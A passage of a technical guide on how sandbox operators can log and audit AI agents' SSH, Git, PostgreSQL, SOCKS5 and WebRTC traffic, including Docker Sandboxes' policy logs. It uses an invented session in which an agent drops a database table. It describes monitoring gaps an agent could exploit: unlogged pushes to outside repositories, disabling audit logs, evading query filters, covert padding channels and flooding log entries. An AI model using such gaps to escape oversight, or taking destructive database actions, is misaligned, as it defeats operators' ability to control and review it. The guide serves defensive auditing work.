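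Even if the client accepts a device's key, the device cannot always log in to the server as the agent, because it has to run one SSH session with the client and another with the server. When the client logs in with a key pair, it signs data that belongs to the first session, and as Ylonen and Lonvick point out, nobody can replay that signature in another session. The device then needs its own credentials for the server. If the client logs in with a password instead, the device could pass it on.

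Storing the encrypted traffic to read later doesn't help much either. SSH has forward secrecy, so someone who later obtains the server's private key still cannot decrypt earlier sessions. The operator would need each session's own keys, which both sides normally discard.

### Action D in the logs

OpenSSH ignores the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable and tries to connect directly to port 22 unless the operator configures it to use the proxy, for example with `ProxyCommand`. The proxy doesn't log direct attempts, whether the firewall blocks them or lets them through.

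If OpenSSH does use the proxy, Squid's stock configuration refuses the connection because it permits CONNECT only to port 443:

```
1791366600.018      3 10.0.0.5 TCP_DENIED/403 3912 CONNECT git.example.org:22 - HIER_NONE/- text/html
```

Suppose that the operator has added port 22 to the permitted ports. The push then takes about six seconds and leaves this line:

```
1791366606.240   6240 10.0.0.5 TCP_TUNNEL/200 7412 CONNECT git.example.org:22 - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.60 -
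```

The port suggests SSH. The server sent back the 7,412 bytes, mostly from the handshake. Squid's default format does not include the 8 MB that left the sandbox. Sorting the log by size to find large transfers would put this push near the bottom.

Limiting CONNECT to port 443 does not fully block SSH, because a server can accept SSH on any port. GitHub accepts it at `ssh.github.com` on port 443 for users whose networks block port 22. A proxy that relays tunnels without examining them would log such a connection much as it logs HTTPS. If Squid intercepts TLS on that port, it receives an SSH banner instead of a TLS handshake and by default returns an error. The `on_unsupported_protocol` setting can make Squid relay such connections instead, so an operator who changes it to fix one broken program may also let SSH through.

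A flow record does include the upload. If the sandbox allows a direct connection, the record might be:

```
09:50:00.000   6.2 s  TCP  10.0.0.5:41822 -> 203.0.113.60:22
   sent      5,561 packets   8,309,172 bytes
   received  2,790 packets     152,453 bytes
```

The sent total is a little over 8 MB because it includes packet headers. Nearly all of the received bytes are TCP acknowledgements.

Zeek, an open-source network traffic monitor, can add details from the unencrypted start of the connection. Its SSH log contains both banners, the chosen encryption methods and a fingerprint of the server's host key. Git hosts publish their fingerprints, so an auditor can check whether the key belongs to the expected host. A match is good evidence but not proof, because a dishonest server could send a copy of another server's public key to a client willing to ignore the bad signature. An observer cannot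 check the signature properly because the signed hash includes the shared secret.

Zeek also estimates whether the login succeeded. It cannot read the server's reply, but replies that accept a login differ in size from those that reject one. According to its documentation, Zeek doesn't report a success if the sizes leave any doubt.

| Question about action D | Squid's tunnel line | Flow record | Zeek |
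|---|---|---|---|
| Which server did the agent contact? | `git.example.org` | `203.0.113.60` | `203.0.113.60`, with its host key |
| Was it SSH? | Probably, from the port | Probably, from the port | Yes |
| Did the login succeed? | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, from packet sizes |
| How much did the agent upload? | Not in the default format | About 8 MB | About 8 MB |
| Which repository and branch did it change? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
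| Which commits did it send? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did the server accept the push? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What size and timing reveal

An 8 MB upload with a small reply is consistent with a push, but copying a file to the server produces the same pattern. A clone or a file download reverses the pattern. A push of one short commit may be only a few kilobytes, so it can look like a command with some output.

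An interactive session looks different, because SSH normally sends each keystroke in its own small packet. Ylonen and Lonvick estimate that such a packet takes about 51 bytes with its TCP/IP headers, compared with 33 without SSH. SSH adds at least four bytes of padding to every packet and rounds up its length, so an observer can only estimate the size of the contents.

Dawn Song, David Wagner and Xuqing Tian showed in 2001 that these small packets could reveal information about passwords. The server normally echoes each typed character back to the screen but does not echo a password, so an observer could tell when somebody was typing a password and how long it was. The time between two keystrokes also depends on which keys are pressed. The researchers built a statistical model of these delays and estimated that it could make a search for a password about 50 times faster.

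Ylonen and Lonvick cite this work and recommend random amounts of padding and dummy messages as a defence. OpenSSH 9.5, released in 2023, added a fuller defence. While a user is typing, the client sends packets at fixed intervals, by default every 20 milliseconds, and it keeps sending fake keystrokes for a random time after the user stops. An observer can still see that somebody is using a terminal but can no longer measure the typing rhythm.

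Keystroke timing matters less for an AI agent than for a person, because an agent usually sends a whole command in a single `exec` request, so there are no keystrokes to time. An auditor can use size and timing to pick out a large upload or a long session for a closer look, but cannot identify the commands from them.

### Git over HTTPS through an intercepting proxy

For Git, the simplest way to get a better log is to stop using SSH. Git can also push over HTTPS, and an intercepting proxy can record the requests. Action D might then produce these lines, leaving out the CONNECT line and a very short test request that Git sends before a large push:

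```
1791366600.410    180 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/401 412 GET https://git.example.org/shop/checkout.git/info/refs? - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.60 text/plain
1791366600.655    210 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/200 1893 GET https://git.example.org/shop/checkout.git/info/refs? - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.60 application/x-git-receive-pack-advertisement
1791366606.902   5930 10.0.0.5 TCP_MISS/200 604 POST https://git.example.org/shop/checkout.git/git-receive-pack - HIER_DIRECT/203.0.113.60 application/x-git-receive-pack-result
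```

The 401 is routine because Git first tries without a login, and the server then requires one. The second line is the request for the list of branches, and the third is the push. The log now shows which repository the agent used and that it was uploading commits.

The log still doesn't show the branch, the commits or the result. The 200 on the last line means the server handled the request, but the server can refuse to update a branch and report the refusal in the body of a 200 response. To get these details, an auditor needs a program in the proxy that reads the request and response bodies. The start of the POST body is easy to parse because it contains a readable instruction for each branch: the old commit's identifier, the new one's, and the branch name. The push creates the branch if the old identifier is all zeros and deletes it if the new one is. Storing only these instructions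 and the server's reply would give the operator most of what an audit needs in a few hundred bytes.

The code itself is harder to recover from a stored body because Git compresses it and may send only the differences from files the server already has. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the repository from before the push. A plain search of the stored body for a leaked password would probably find nothing.

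Switching to HTTPS requires Git to trust the proxy's CA and to log in with a token instead of an SSH key. The proxy can read that token, so the operator has to protect the proxy and keep the token out of its logs. Some projects refer to other repositories by SSH addresses, and those downloads will fail once the firewall blocks port 22. Git's `insteadOf` setting can rewrite these addresses to HTTPS. The firewall rule is still necessary because an agent that can edit Git's configuration can switch back to SSH.

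### An SSH gateway

HTTPS solves the problem only for Git. An agent that has to log in to servers still needs SSH, and the operator can record those sessions with an SSH gateway. The gateway accepts the agent's SSH connection, opens a second one to the destination and relays the decrypted data between them, much as an intercepting proxy does for HTTPS. The operator installs the gateway's host key in the sandbox so that the client accepts it without a warning, and gives the gateway its own credentials for each destination.

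A gateway that also understands Git's protocol could record action D like this:

```
09:50:00.412  run-4471  exec    git-receive-pack 'shop/checkout.git'
09:50:00.655  run-4471  update  refs/heads/fix-311  9f2c41d -> 4b7a90e
09:50:06.198  run-4471  result  refs/heads/fix-311  ok
```

Any recording gateway could write the first line, because the command is part of SSH. The other two lines come from the Git data inside the channel, and a general-purpose gateway may store that data without interpreting it.

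For a terminal session, a gateway can save everything that appears on the screen so that an auditor can play it back. This is content-level recording, but it may not explain much. If the agent uploads a script and then runs `./fix.sh`, the terminal recording shows that command and the script's output, and the auditor has to look for the script itself in the recorded file transfer. For a forwarded port, the gateway can record the real destination, but the data may be TLS traffic that it cannot read. Most operators should refuse port forwarding at the gateway unless a task needs it.

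The gateway also blocks a small covert channel. Ylonen and Lonvick acknowledge that a program can send hidden information in SSH's padding and dummy messages. Padding belongs to a single SSH session, so a gateway discards the agent's padding and generates its own for the second session.

A jump host, which companies often use to control access to internal servers, can usually log the destination's host and port but none of the commands. This is because the client usually asks the jump host to forward a connection with `direct-tcpip` and then runs a second, fully encrypted SSH session through it.

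The main drawback of a recording gateway is that operators must trust it with credentials for every server the agents use, and with the agents' commands, files and perhaps passwords. An attacker who breaks into it gets all of them. Agents also lose SSH access when the gateway fails. However, the sandbox no longer needs the real credentials. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into revealing its keys, the attacker gets only a key for the gateway, which the operator can revoke when the run ends.

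### The Git host's audit log

The operator can also get a record from the Git host, because the server that receives the push can identify which repository changed. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists the events `git.clone`, `git.fetch` and `git.push`. Each contains the time, account, repository, client software and whether the transfer used SSH or HTTPS, among other fields. None has a field for the branch, the commits or the amount of data. The `git` category also has no event for a push that the server refused.

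Many other GitHub events have fields that mark the account as a bot or an AI agent, but the three Git events do not. If an agent uses a developer's key, the event will show the developer's name. Giving the agent its own account avoids this. GitLab also logs pushes, pulls and clones by signed-in users. The sample in GitLab's *Audit event schema* identifies the client by the name of its deploy key (an SSH key that belongs to a project rather than a person), so giving each agent its own deploy key would identify it there.

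GitHub keeps Git events for seven days, while the main audit log covers the last 180 days, according to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*. An investigation that starts two weeks after a push will find no `git.push` event unless somebody saved it. Git events don't appear in the audit log's web interface, and reading them through GitHub's API requires the Enterprise Cloud plan. An owner can also download them by date range but cannot otherwise filter them first, according to GitHub's *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise*.

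To keep the events longer, the operator has to copy them elsewhere. Panther, a security monitoring service, can fetch new audit events from GitHub's API every minute. GitHub can also send them to an outside system as they occur. GitHub introduced this option in *Audit log streaming is now in public beta* (2021), where it promised to deliver events in near real time and to store up to seven days of events if the customer paused the stream.

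Events can reach GitHub's audit log late. GitHub (2026) reported that the log was unavailable for 28 minutes on April 1 and that new events arrived up to 29 minutes late, though none were lost. An investigator who finds no event for a push made minutes ago should check again later.

Companies that run GitHub on their own servers have to turn on Git events in the audit log. According to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*, administrators can do this only after setting a limit on how long the server keeps audit data, and the events still don't appear in searches. GitHub also warns that the events can take up a lot of storage.

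Exports and the REST API omit Git events started in a browser or through GitHub's APIs. For example, when a user merges a pull request in the browser, GitHub updates the branch, but the export omits the resulting push. An agent that merges its work through the API could likewise change the main branch without a `git.push` event appearing in the operator's copy of the log. An intercepting proxy would log that API call as an ordinary HTTPS request.

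Webhooks, which are messages that GitHub sends to the operator's server when something happens in a repository, can supply the missing commit details. The message for a push includes the branch and the commits. The operator has to set up the webhook before the push, but the resulting record doesn't expire after seven days and doesn't depend on decrypting anything.

The most serious gap is in recording pushes to repositories that belong to somebody else. An organisation's audit log covers activity that affects that organisation, so if an agent pushes the company's code to a stranger's repository on GitHub, the company's log will have no `git.push` event and its webhooks will send nothing. The proxy's tunnel line will look the same as for a legitimate push, because both go to `github.com` on port 22 and the server presents the same host key. The repository's name is in the encrypted `exec`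 request, which only a gateway could read. If the agent had to use HTTPS, the name would be in the URL, and an intercepting proxy could refuse the push before any code left the sandbox.

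## Database connections and other raw TCP and UDP traffic

In action E, the agent runs three queries over one connection to a PostgreSQL database. Programs control PostgreSQL with SQL, a language for reading and changing tables. Like SSH, PostgreSQL's protocol runs directly over TCP and doesn't use HTTP.

### Programs that ignore proxy settings

The `HTTPS_PROXY` variable works only in programs that read it, and the code for this is normally part of an HTTP library. A database driver doesn't need an HTTP library and instead opens a TCP connection directly to the host and port in its own settings. PostgreSQL's *Environment Variables* lists more than 40 variables for libpq, the client library that many PostgreSQL drivers use, and none of them specifies a proxy. Most mail clients and custom socket programs also connect directly.

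If the firewall blocks direct connections, as in simedw's sandboxes, the driver fails and the proxy logs nothing. The failure can be slow. PostgreSQL's client library, libpq, has no connection time limit by default, according to a copy of the PostgreSQL 18 manual hosted by begriffs open source, so if the firewall drops its packets, libpq waits until the operating system ends the attempt.

If the firewall permits the connection, the driver works normally and the proxy still logs nothing.

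The operator can also log the connection by sending it through a relay, a program that forwards TCP data without interpreting it. A firewall rule can redirect the driver's packets to the relay, or the operator can put the relay's address in the driver's settings. For libpq, the operator can set `PGHOSTADDR` to the relay's address and keep the database's hostname in `PGHOST`, which libpq needs to check the certificate.

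### How SOCKS5 works

SOCKS5 is a standard protocol for relaying raw TCP and UDP traffic. Leech, Ganis and colleagues designed it in *SOCKS Protocol Version 5* (RFC 1928, 1996) to let programs cross a firewall whatever application protocol they use.

The client opens a TCP connection to the relay, normally on port 1080, and lists the login methods it supports. The relay chooses one, such as a username and password. If the operator gives each agent run its own username, the relay can log which run made each connection. The client then sends its request. For a PostgreSQL server at `db.example.net`, the request in hexadecimal would be:

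```
05 01 00 03 0e 64 62 2e 65 78 61 6d 70 6c 65 2e 6e 65 74 15 38
```

The bytes mean version 5, the CONNECT command, a reserved zero, a hostname (type 3) of 14 characters, the hostname itself, and port 5432. The relay replies with a code. Code 0 means that it opened the connection, 2 means that its rules forbid the connection, and 5 means that the destination refused it. If the relay logs these codes, an auditor can tell a blocked connection from a server that was switched off.

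After a successful reply, the relay passes data in both directions. It can record the destination, the times and the number of bytes sent each way, much as an HTTP proxy can for a CONNECT tunnel.

### Who looks up the name

The client can instead look up the hostname itself and put the resulting IP address in the request:

```
05 01 00 01 cb 00 71 50 15 38
```

Here the type is 1, for an IPv4 address, and the next four bytes are `203.0.113.80`, so the relay's log has no hostname. An auditor could look up the address later, but many databases at a cloud provider can share an address, and the provider can reassign it. A rule that permits `db.example.net` by name also won't match this request.

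A client that looks up names itself sends the DNS query separately from its connection to the relay. If the firewall blocks direct DNS, the client fails before it contacts the relay. If the firewall allows it, the relay doesn't record the lookup. In curl, a `socks5h://` proxy address leaves the lookup to the relay, while `socks5://` makes curl do it. Operators should use `socks5h://` where a program offers both.

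### Getting a program to use SOCKS5

A program can send these requests only if it supports SOCKS5. Leech and colleagues expected developers to recompile or relink their programs with a SOCKS library. Java's standard network code can use a SOCKS relay, so a Java database driver may need only a setting, but libpq has no such setting.

Wrappers such as proxychains can add SOCKS5 to an existing program by replacing the system's connection function when the program starts. The replacement doesn't work for programs that bypass the shared system library, as many written in Go do, and an agent can start a program without the wrapper. A small forwarder inside the sandbox is more dependable. It listens on a local port and turns each connection from the database driver into a SOCKS5 request. The firewall still has to block direct connections, or the agent can connect to the database's real address.

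### UDP through SOCKS5

SOCKS5 can also relay UDP. The client sends a UDP ASSOCIATE request over TCP, and the relay replies with an address and port for the client's UDP packets. Each packet to the relay starts with a short header that contains the packet's destination. The relay removes the header and forwards the rest.

The UDP ASSOCIATE request also has address and port fields, but these contain the client's own address and port, or zeros if the client doesn't know them yet. A relay that logs only the request therefore omits the destination. To log the destination, the relay has to read the header of each packet, and one association can include packets to hundreds of destinations.

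Leech and colleagues specify that the relay drops packets it cannot or will not forward. The client gets no error, so only the relay can record the refusal. The UDP association ends when the client's TCP connection to the relay closes, so the log can include a definite end time, which a flow record of direct UDP traffic lacks. However, many SOCKS5 relays don't support UDP ASSOCIATE and accept only TCP.

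SOCKS5's third command, BIND, tells the relay to accept an incoming connection for the client. Some old file-transfer software needs this. Refusing BIND is safer for an agent, because the command lets an outside machine open a connection into the sandbox.

### PostgreSQL's TLS negotiation

A TLS connection normally begins with a ClientHello. A PostgreSQL client traditionally first sends an SSLRequest, an eight-byte message that asks whether the server supports encryption:

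```
00 00 00 08 04 d2 16 2f
```

According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the server answers with a single letter, `S` if it will use TLS and `N` if it won't. After `S`, the client sends its ClientHello and the two sides complete an ordinary TLS handshake.

An interceptor that expects a ClientHello first will not recognise this connection, because a TLS handshake starts with the byte `16` and the SSLRequest starts with `00`. By default, Squid would return an error, as it would for the SSH banner in action D. Many mail servers cause the same problem with STARTTLS, a command that switches a plain-text connection to TLS.

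A PostgreSQL server can tell a TLS handshake from an ordinary startup message by the first byte, so it can accept both kinds of connection on one port. Stark pointed out in *Experiments with Postgres and SSL* that a startup message begins with its length, so its first byte could match that of a TLS handshake only if the message were enormous. PostgreSQL 17 (2024) used this difference to add a simpler way to start TLS. The option `sslnegotiation=direct` makes the client send the ClientHello at once, which saves a round trip. Linnakangas notes in *Support TLS handshake directly without SSLRequest negotiation* that this also suits general TLS proxies that don't understand PostgreSQL's protocol.

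With direct negotiation, such a proxy can read the SNI and log the hostname, even if the client looked up the name itself. The option is off by default and needs version 17 or later on the server. The client must also require encryption, with `sslmode=require` or a stricter setting.

Direct negotiation doesn't make the queries readable to an HTTP proxy. The client has to specify `postgresql` as its application protocol in the handshake. If the proxy accepts only HTTP, the connection will probably fail. If it accepts `postgresql` and decrypts the data, it still needs software to interpret the stream of database messages.

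A PostgreSQL connection may also be unencrypted. libpq's default, `sslmode=prefer`, tries TLS first and falls back to plain text if that fails. A packet capture of a plain-text connection would contain every query and result, but a relay's ordinary log would be no more detailed than for an encrypted one.

### Action E through a relay

Suppose that the agent in the invented session runs these queries while it works on the refund bug:

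```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 77;
SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 77;
DROP TABLE order_backup;
```

The first two read from tables. The third deletes a table and everything in it. The operator's SOCKS5 relay might write this line when the connection closes:

```
09:55:05.010  run-4471  CONNECT db.example.net:5432  203.0.113.80  succeeded  4.8 s  sent 2,140  received 9,312
```

Nothing here shows that the agent deleted a table. If its third query had been `SELECT id FROM payments;` instead of the DROP, it would have sent exactly the same number of bytes, because both statements are 24 characters long. Before encryption, PostgreSQL's reply to the DROP takes 22 bytes, and its reply to that SELECT would take 48 bytes if the table were empty. An auditor who didn't already have the queries could not interpret a 26-byte difference in the total.

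A large total is more useful. If the relay received 400 MB from the database, the agent probably copied out a lot of data, and a large upload could be a bulk import. But a small upload can still do serious damage, because the most destructive SQL statements are often among the shortest.

Packet timing isn't a reliable way to count queries either. According to the manual's chapter on the protocol, also hosted by begriffs open source, a client can put several SQL statements in one message or send a series of queries without waiting for replies.

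A short extra connection to the database may be a request to cancel a running query rather than a new session. The client opens a second connection, sends the cancel request and gets no direct reply. The relay would log this as a separate connection, whether or not the cancellation worked.

Closing a connection at the relay doesn't reliably stop a query. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the server will probably finish a statement other than a SELECT before it notices that the client has disconnected. If the statement isn't part of a larger transaction (a group of changes that succeed or fail together), the server may save its changes. If an operator cuts off the agent during a long DELETE, the log entry could therefore end before the deletion finishes.

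### Logging queries in a database proxy

A protocol-aware database proxy can record the queries themselves. It accepts the driver's connection, answers the SSLRequest, decrypts the session and opens its own connection to the database. It reads each message before forwarding it, so it can log the SQL with the name of the agent run and block statements.

The driver may accept this proxy without a new certificate. Crunchy Data's *SSL Support* warns that PostgreSQL clients do not verify the server's certificate by default, so an attacker could impersonate the server as the proxy does. It is better to turn on full verification (`sslmode=verify-full`) and install the proxy's CA in the sandbox.

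The proxy also normally needs its own credentials for the database. PostgreSQL's usual password login can include channel binding, which ties the login to the server's certificate, and libpq uses it by default when it can. Because the proxy presents a different certificate, it cannot forward a login that uses channel binding. Storing the credentials in the proxy, as with an SSH gateway, keeps the real password out of the sandbox but makes the proxy a more valuable target. If the proxy uses one account for all runs, the database log will show that account for every agent.

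Database drivers often send the SQL with placeholders, such as `WHERE id = $1`, and then send the values separately. The proxy has to log both, or the record won't show which row the agent read.

The text of a SQL query doesn't always show what the query does. A query that calls a stored function may delete a table even though the words `DROP TABLE` never cross the network. A statement can also assemble another statement from pieces of text while it runs. A filter that searches for `DROP TABLE` would therefore catch mistakes but not an agent determined to evade it. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete tables is a stronger control.

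### The database's own audit log

pgAudit, an extension to PostgreSQL, records statements inside the database server. Its documentation gives an example in which a block of code creates a table called `important_table` but splits the name into two strings. PostgreSQL's ordinary statement log contains only that block, as a database proxy's log would. pgAudit adds an entry with the CREATE TABLE statement that the block produced and the table's full name.

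For action E, pgAudit might write:

```
2026-10-07 09:55:00.680 UTC agent shop [8123]: LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,READ,SELECT,,,SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 77;,<not logged>
2026-10-07 09:55:02.115 UTC agent shop [8123]: LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,2,1,READ,SELECT,,,SELECT * FROM refunds WHERE order_id = 77;,<not logged>
2026-10-07 09:55:04.390 UTC agent shop [8123]: LOG:  AUDIT: SESSION,3,1,DDL,DROP TABLE,TABLE,public.order_backup,DROP TABLE order_backup;,<not logged>
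```

Each line starts with the time, the database account (`agent`), the database (`shop`) and the process number. `DDL` is the class of statements that change a database's structure. `<not logged>` means pgAudit left out any values the client sent separately from the statement, as it does by default.

pgAudit logs nothing until an administrator selects the classes to record. To reduce the volume, the administrator can instead log access to particular tables, but this mode covers only SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. It would miss both a DROP TABLE and a TRUNCATE, which empties a table. For an agent's account, it makes sense to log at least the classes for writes and for structural changes.

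The log may also not match what the database saved. According to pgAudit's *Caveats*, a server crash or a full disk can lose the entry for a saved change. The log can include changes that the database later undid, because pgAudit records a statement when it runs.

| Question about action E | SOCKS5 relay | Database proxy | pgAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which server did the agent contact? | `db.example.net` | `db.example.net` | The server that keeps the log |
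| How many statements did it run? | Unknown | Three | Three |
| Did it delete anything? | Unknown | The table `order_backup` | The table `order_backup` |
| Did the deletion succeed? | Unknown | Yes, from the server's replies | Probably |
| What did the first two queries return? | Unknown | The rows, if the proxy stores results | Unknown |

### Who controls each record

The sandbox operator can run the database proxy and store its log where the agent can't access it. The log covers only connections that pass through the proxy, so the operator has to block other routes to the database.

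pgAudit covers connections from any source, but the people who run the database control it. Only a superuser, an account with unrestricted rights, can change its settings, and pgAudit cannot reliably audit superusers. Developers often use a superuser account on a test database because it is convenient. An agent that inherits such an account can turn off its own audit log.

On a cloud service, the agent may be able to turn off auditing without a database superuser account. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* explains how to do this with a setting in the cloud console or a command-line tool. An agent with the right cloud credentials could change that setting over HTTPS, and an intercepting proxy would record the request. The operator should keep those credentials out of the sandbox and copy the audit log to a separate system.

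If a third party owns the database, the operator normally cannot install pgAudit or read the server's logs. The owner may supply a record on request, but decides what it contains and how long to keep it. The operator can still use a database proxy to log its own side of the connection if it has credentials and the owner permits the connection.

Neither remedy helps when an agent sends data to a stranger's PostgreSQL server and the network lets it connect directly. If the connection went through a relay, the operator would have the server's address and a large count of sent bytes. The operator can prevent the upload by allowing connections only to named database servers.

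### WebRTC and other UDP traffic

Besides QUIC, a sandbox's UDP traffic may include DNS lookups, clock synchronisation and live audio. Live audio matters most for agents that talk to people. OpenAI's Realtime API, for example, accepts voice sessions over WebRTC, a set of standards for sending live audio, video and data between programs.

A WebRTC session with a model API usually starts with an HTTPS request. The client sends a description of the audio formats it supports and a fingerprint of its certificate. The server returns its own description, with the addresses and UDP ports on which it can receive audio. Before the audio starts, the client tests the addresses with small UDP packets, and the two sides agree on encryption keys using DTLS, a version of TLS for UDP.

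An HTTP proxy can log the opening request, which may finish in under a second. If the firewall permits UDP, a ten-minute conversation can follow over UDP without appearing in that log. An auditor could easily mistake the session for a single short API call.

A flow record of the conversation might look like this:

```
10:00:01.200  600.4 s  UDP  10.0.0.5:50312 -> 203.0.113.90:40012
   sent     30,412 packets   3,968,300 bytes
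   received 30,377 packets   3,961,940 bytes
```

This connection-level record gives the server's address, the ports, the duration and the amount of data sent each way. About 50 packets per second in each direction is typical of live audio, which programs often send in 20-millisecond pieces. The record doesn't include the hostname or what anyone said.

It also doesn't show the model's tool calls. The Realtime API can send these and other events, such as transcripts, alongside the audio in the same encrypted WebRTC flow. A tool call to cancel a customer's order would add a few packets to 30,000 others.

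An observer can use a packet capture to estimate how many WebRTC audio packets the network lost, because WebRTC normally encrypts the audio but leaves each packet's sequence number and timestamp readable. Installing the proxy's CA doesn't expose the audio, because each side checks the other's certificate against the fingerprint from the opening exchange.

A SOCKS5 relay that supports UDP could log the session with the name of the agent run, but few WebRTC clients can use one. The relay's log might also list addresses that the client tested but never used for audio.

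If the operator blocks UDP, some WebRTC clients can send the audio over TCP through a relay server, and the log will then show the relay server instead of the model's server. Other clients will fail. The operator can instead connect to the Realtime API over WebSocket, which an intercepting proxy can record message by message. The audio may pause for longer on a poor network, because TCP holds back later data until it has resent a lost packet. For an agent in a data centre, a record of the tool calls is usually worth that risk.

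## Docker Sandboxes and E2B: two treatments of non-HTTP traffic

Operators who don't want to build their own firewall, relay and gateways can use a ready-made sandbox. Its design determines what the logs record about an agent's SSH, database and UDP traffic. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine, normally on the developer's own computer, and filters the traffic through a proxy on the same computer. E2B rents out sandboxes in its cloud, and customers can route their sandboxes' TCP connections through their own SOCKS5 proxy.

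### How Docker's rules changed during 2026

Between March and November, Docker twice changed how it handles non-HTTP traffic, so a guide that is a few months old can be wrong about the current version.

According to Docker's *Network policies*, on March 10 traffic could leave a sandbox only through an HTTP and HTTPS proxy, and Docker blocked raw TCP and UDP connections. The document's sample log includes a blocked connection to port 22 of `192.168.1.100`. By default, web traffic could go anywhere except private networks and the developer's own machine, and the proxy decrypted HTTPS. For hosts on a bypass list, the proxy relayed a TCP tunnel without inspecting the contents, so a program could in principle have sent SSH to one of them through a CONNECT request.

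In May, Docker released version 0.29.0, which let operators allow "binary TCP protocols like SSH". By May 25 an operator could permit such a connection by IP address and port, for example `10.1.2.3:22`, according to Docker's *Policies*. No rule could unblock UDP or ICMP. Docker's *Local policy* still listed the same limits on August 6. Address rules suit an internal server but are awkward for Git hosts and cloud databases, whose addresses can change.

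By November 26, a rule could name the host, as in `myhost:22`, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*. UDP traffic could also leave the sandbox, but only if the operator enabled the experimental UDP egress option and added an allow rule for UDP.

| Documentation as of | SSH, databases and other raw TCP | UDP |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | Blocked | Blocked |
| May 25 and August 6 | Allowed by IP address and port | Blocked |
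| November 26 | Allowed by hostname or IP address | Blocked unless the operator enables the experimental option and adds a rule |

### Recovering a hostname from DNS

A rule that names a host is hard to apply to SSH or PostgreSQL, because an SSH connection contains no readable hostname and a PostgreSQL connection normally doesn't start with one. Docker instead gets the name from the sandbox's own DNS resolver.

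For action E, this would work roughly as follows. The database driver asks the resolver for `db.example.net`, which answers `203.0.113.80`. When the driver then connects to port 5432 at that address, Docker finds the earlier lookup and checks the connection against the rules for `db.example.net:5432`. A test version Docker published in May already tracked hostnames separately for each sandbox, so that Docker doesn't match one sandbox's connection to a hostname another sandbox looked up.

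If a program connects to an IP address without first doing a DNS lookup, Docker cannot recover a hostname, so the operator needs a rule for the address itself. The same should apply to a program that looks up names through an encrypted DNS service outside the sandbox.

Shared addresses are a harder problem. In its release notes for version 0.54.0, from November 16, Docker (2026) mentions limits on blocking by hostname when an allowed host and a denied host share an IP address. If a program has looked up both names, the connection doesn't show which host the program was trying to reach. An auditor should therefore treat a recovered name as an inference from an earlier lookup, and as weaker evidence than the address. Docker's sample logs have only one destination column, with no separate column for the address behind a name.

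The resolver may also close most of the DNS gap in INNOQ's sandbox, where a program could smuggle data out in the names it looked up. In August, Docker (2026) fixed a bug in version 0.39.0 so that lookups succeed for any host that the policy allows on any port. This implies that the resolver refuses names that no rule allows. A wildcard rule could still let data out if an attacker controls the domain it covers.

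### Docker's policy log

The command `sbx policy log` shows which hosts the sandboxes tried to reach, with blocked and allowed requests in separate lists. Docker's May documentation has a sample in which one of the allowed entries contains these values:

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `SANDBOX` | `my-sandbox` | The sandbox that made the requests |
| `TYPE` | `network` | The kind of policy that applied |
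| `HOST` | `api.anthropic.com` | The destination, here a model provider's API |
| `PROXY` | `forward` | The route out of the sandbox |
| `RULE` | `domain-allowed` | The rule that matched |
| `REASON` | Empty | Extra context, if Docker recorded any |
| `LAST SEEN` | `10:15:23 29-Jan` | The time of the latest request |
| `COUNT` | 42 | The number of requests |

The PROXY column can have five values. Docker's *Monitoring policies* lists them, and the November troubleshooting guide adds which routes decrypt TLS:

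| Value in `PROXY` | What happened |
|---|---|
| `forward` | The client used the proxy, which decrypts TLS and can add credentials |
| `forward-bypass` | The client used the proxy, which relayed TLS without decrypting it |
| `transparent` | Docker intercepted a connection from a client that didn't know about the proxy, and relayed TLS without decrypting it |
| `network` | The traffic was not HTTP |
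| `browser-open` | A program in the sandbox asked to open a URL in the browser on the host |

Adding credentials means that the proxy inserts an API key into the request, so the agent never holds the key.

In the PROXY column, `network` marks non-HTTP traffic, but in the TYPE column it names a kind of policy. As of July 11, every entry had the type `network` because the log didn't yet cover filesystem rules, according to Docker's *sbx policy log*. A script that searches whole lines for `network` to find SSH connections will therefore match every entry.

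With `browser-open`, Docker checks the URL before opening it in the host's browser. That browser makes its requests from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's log presumably doesn't record what the page loads.

### What a count leaves out

The sample entry combines 42 requests but gives the time of only the last one. The other 41 could have come in the same minute or over several days. The entry also has no byte counts, durations or URLs, so it contains less information than even a connection-level record.

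On the `forward` route the proxy decrypts the requests and could log each method and path, but the table has only one entry for the host, so encryption doesn't explain the missing URLs. The entry would be the same whether all 42 requests read data or one of them deleted it.

For the other two web routes, it isn't clear whether the number is a count of requests or connections. The sample shows a count of 18 for `registry.npmjs.org`, a JavaScript package registry, on the `forward-bypass` route. The proxy can't count requests inside a connection it doesn't decrypt, so these are probably connections. Docker's documentation uses the word "requests" for both routes.

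An operator can recover some of the timing by saving the log once a minute with the `--json` option and comparing the counts. If a host's count rises from 42 to 45, three requests happened in that minute.

Docker's documentation has also been inconsistent about the format. The reference page for the deprecated `docker sandbox network log` command shows one line per request with the time, method and full URL, while the March guide to the same command shows the summary with counts. An operator should check the installed version's output before relying on either.

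Two later changes affect the list of blocked requests. Since version 0.38.0, released on August 6, the log includes blocked HTTPS connections even if the client abandons the TLS handshake. A rise in blocked connections after that upgrade may therefore reflect the change in logging rather than a change in the agent's behavior. Since version 0.53.0, released on November 11, the first 20 refused UDP destinations on each sandbox's network get their own entries while UDP egress is off. Any others share an entry called `<further blocked attempts>`. An agent could hide an attempt by first using up the 20 entries on harmless addresses, but the traffic would still be blocked.

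### Docker's organisation audit records

Docker sells companies a more detailed record as part of its AI Governance subscription. According to Docker's *Audit logs*, as of November 18 this record covers signed-in users who have a licence and work under an enforced organisation policy. Docker Sandboxes users without a licence have only the policy log.

Each policy decision produces its own record. As of November 20, Docker's *record reference* lists fields for the time, user, sandbox, destination host and port, protocol, decision and matching rule. These records therefore include the individual times that the policy log combines.

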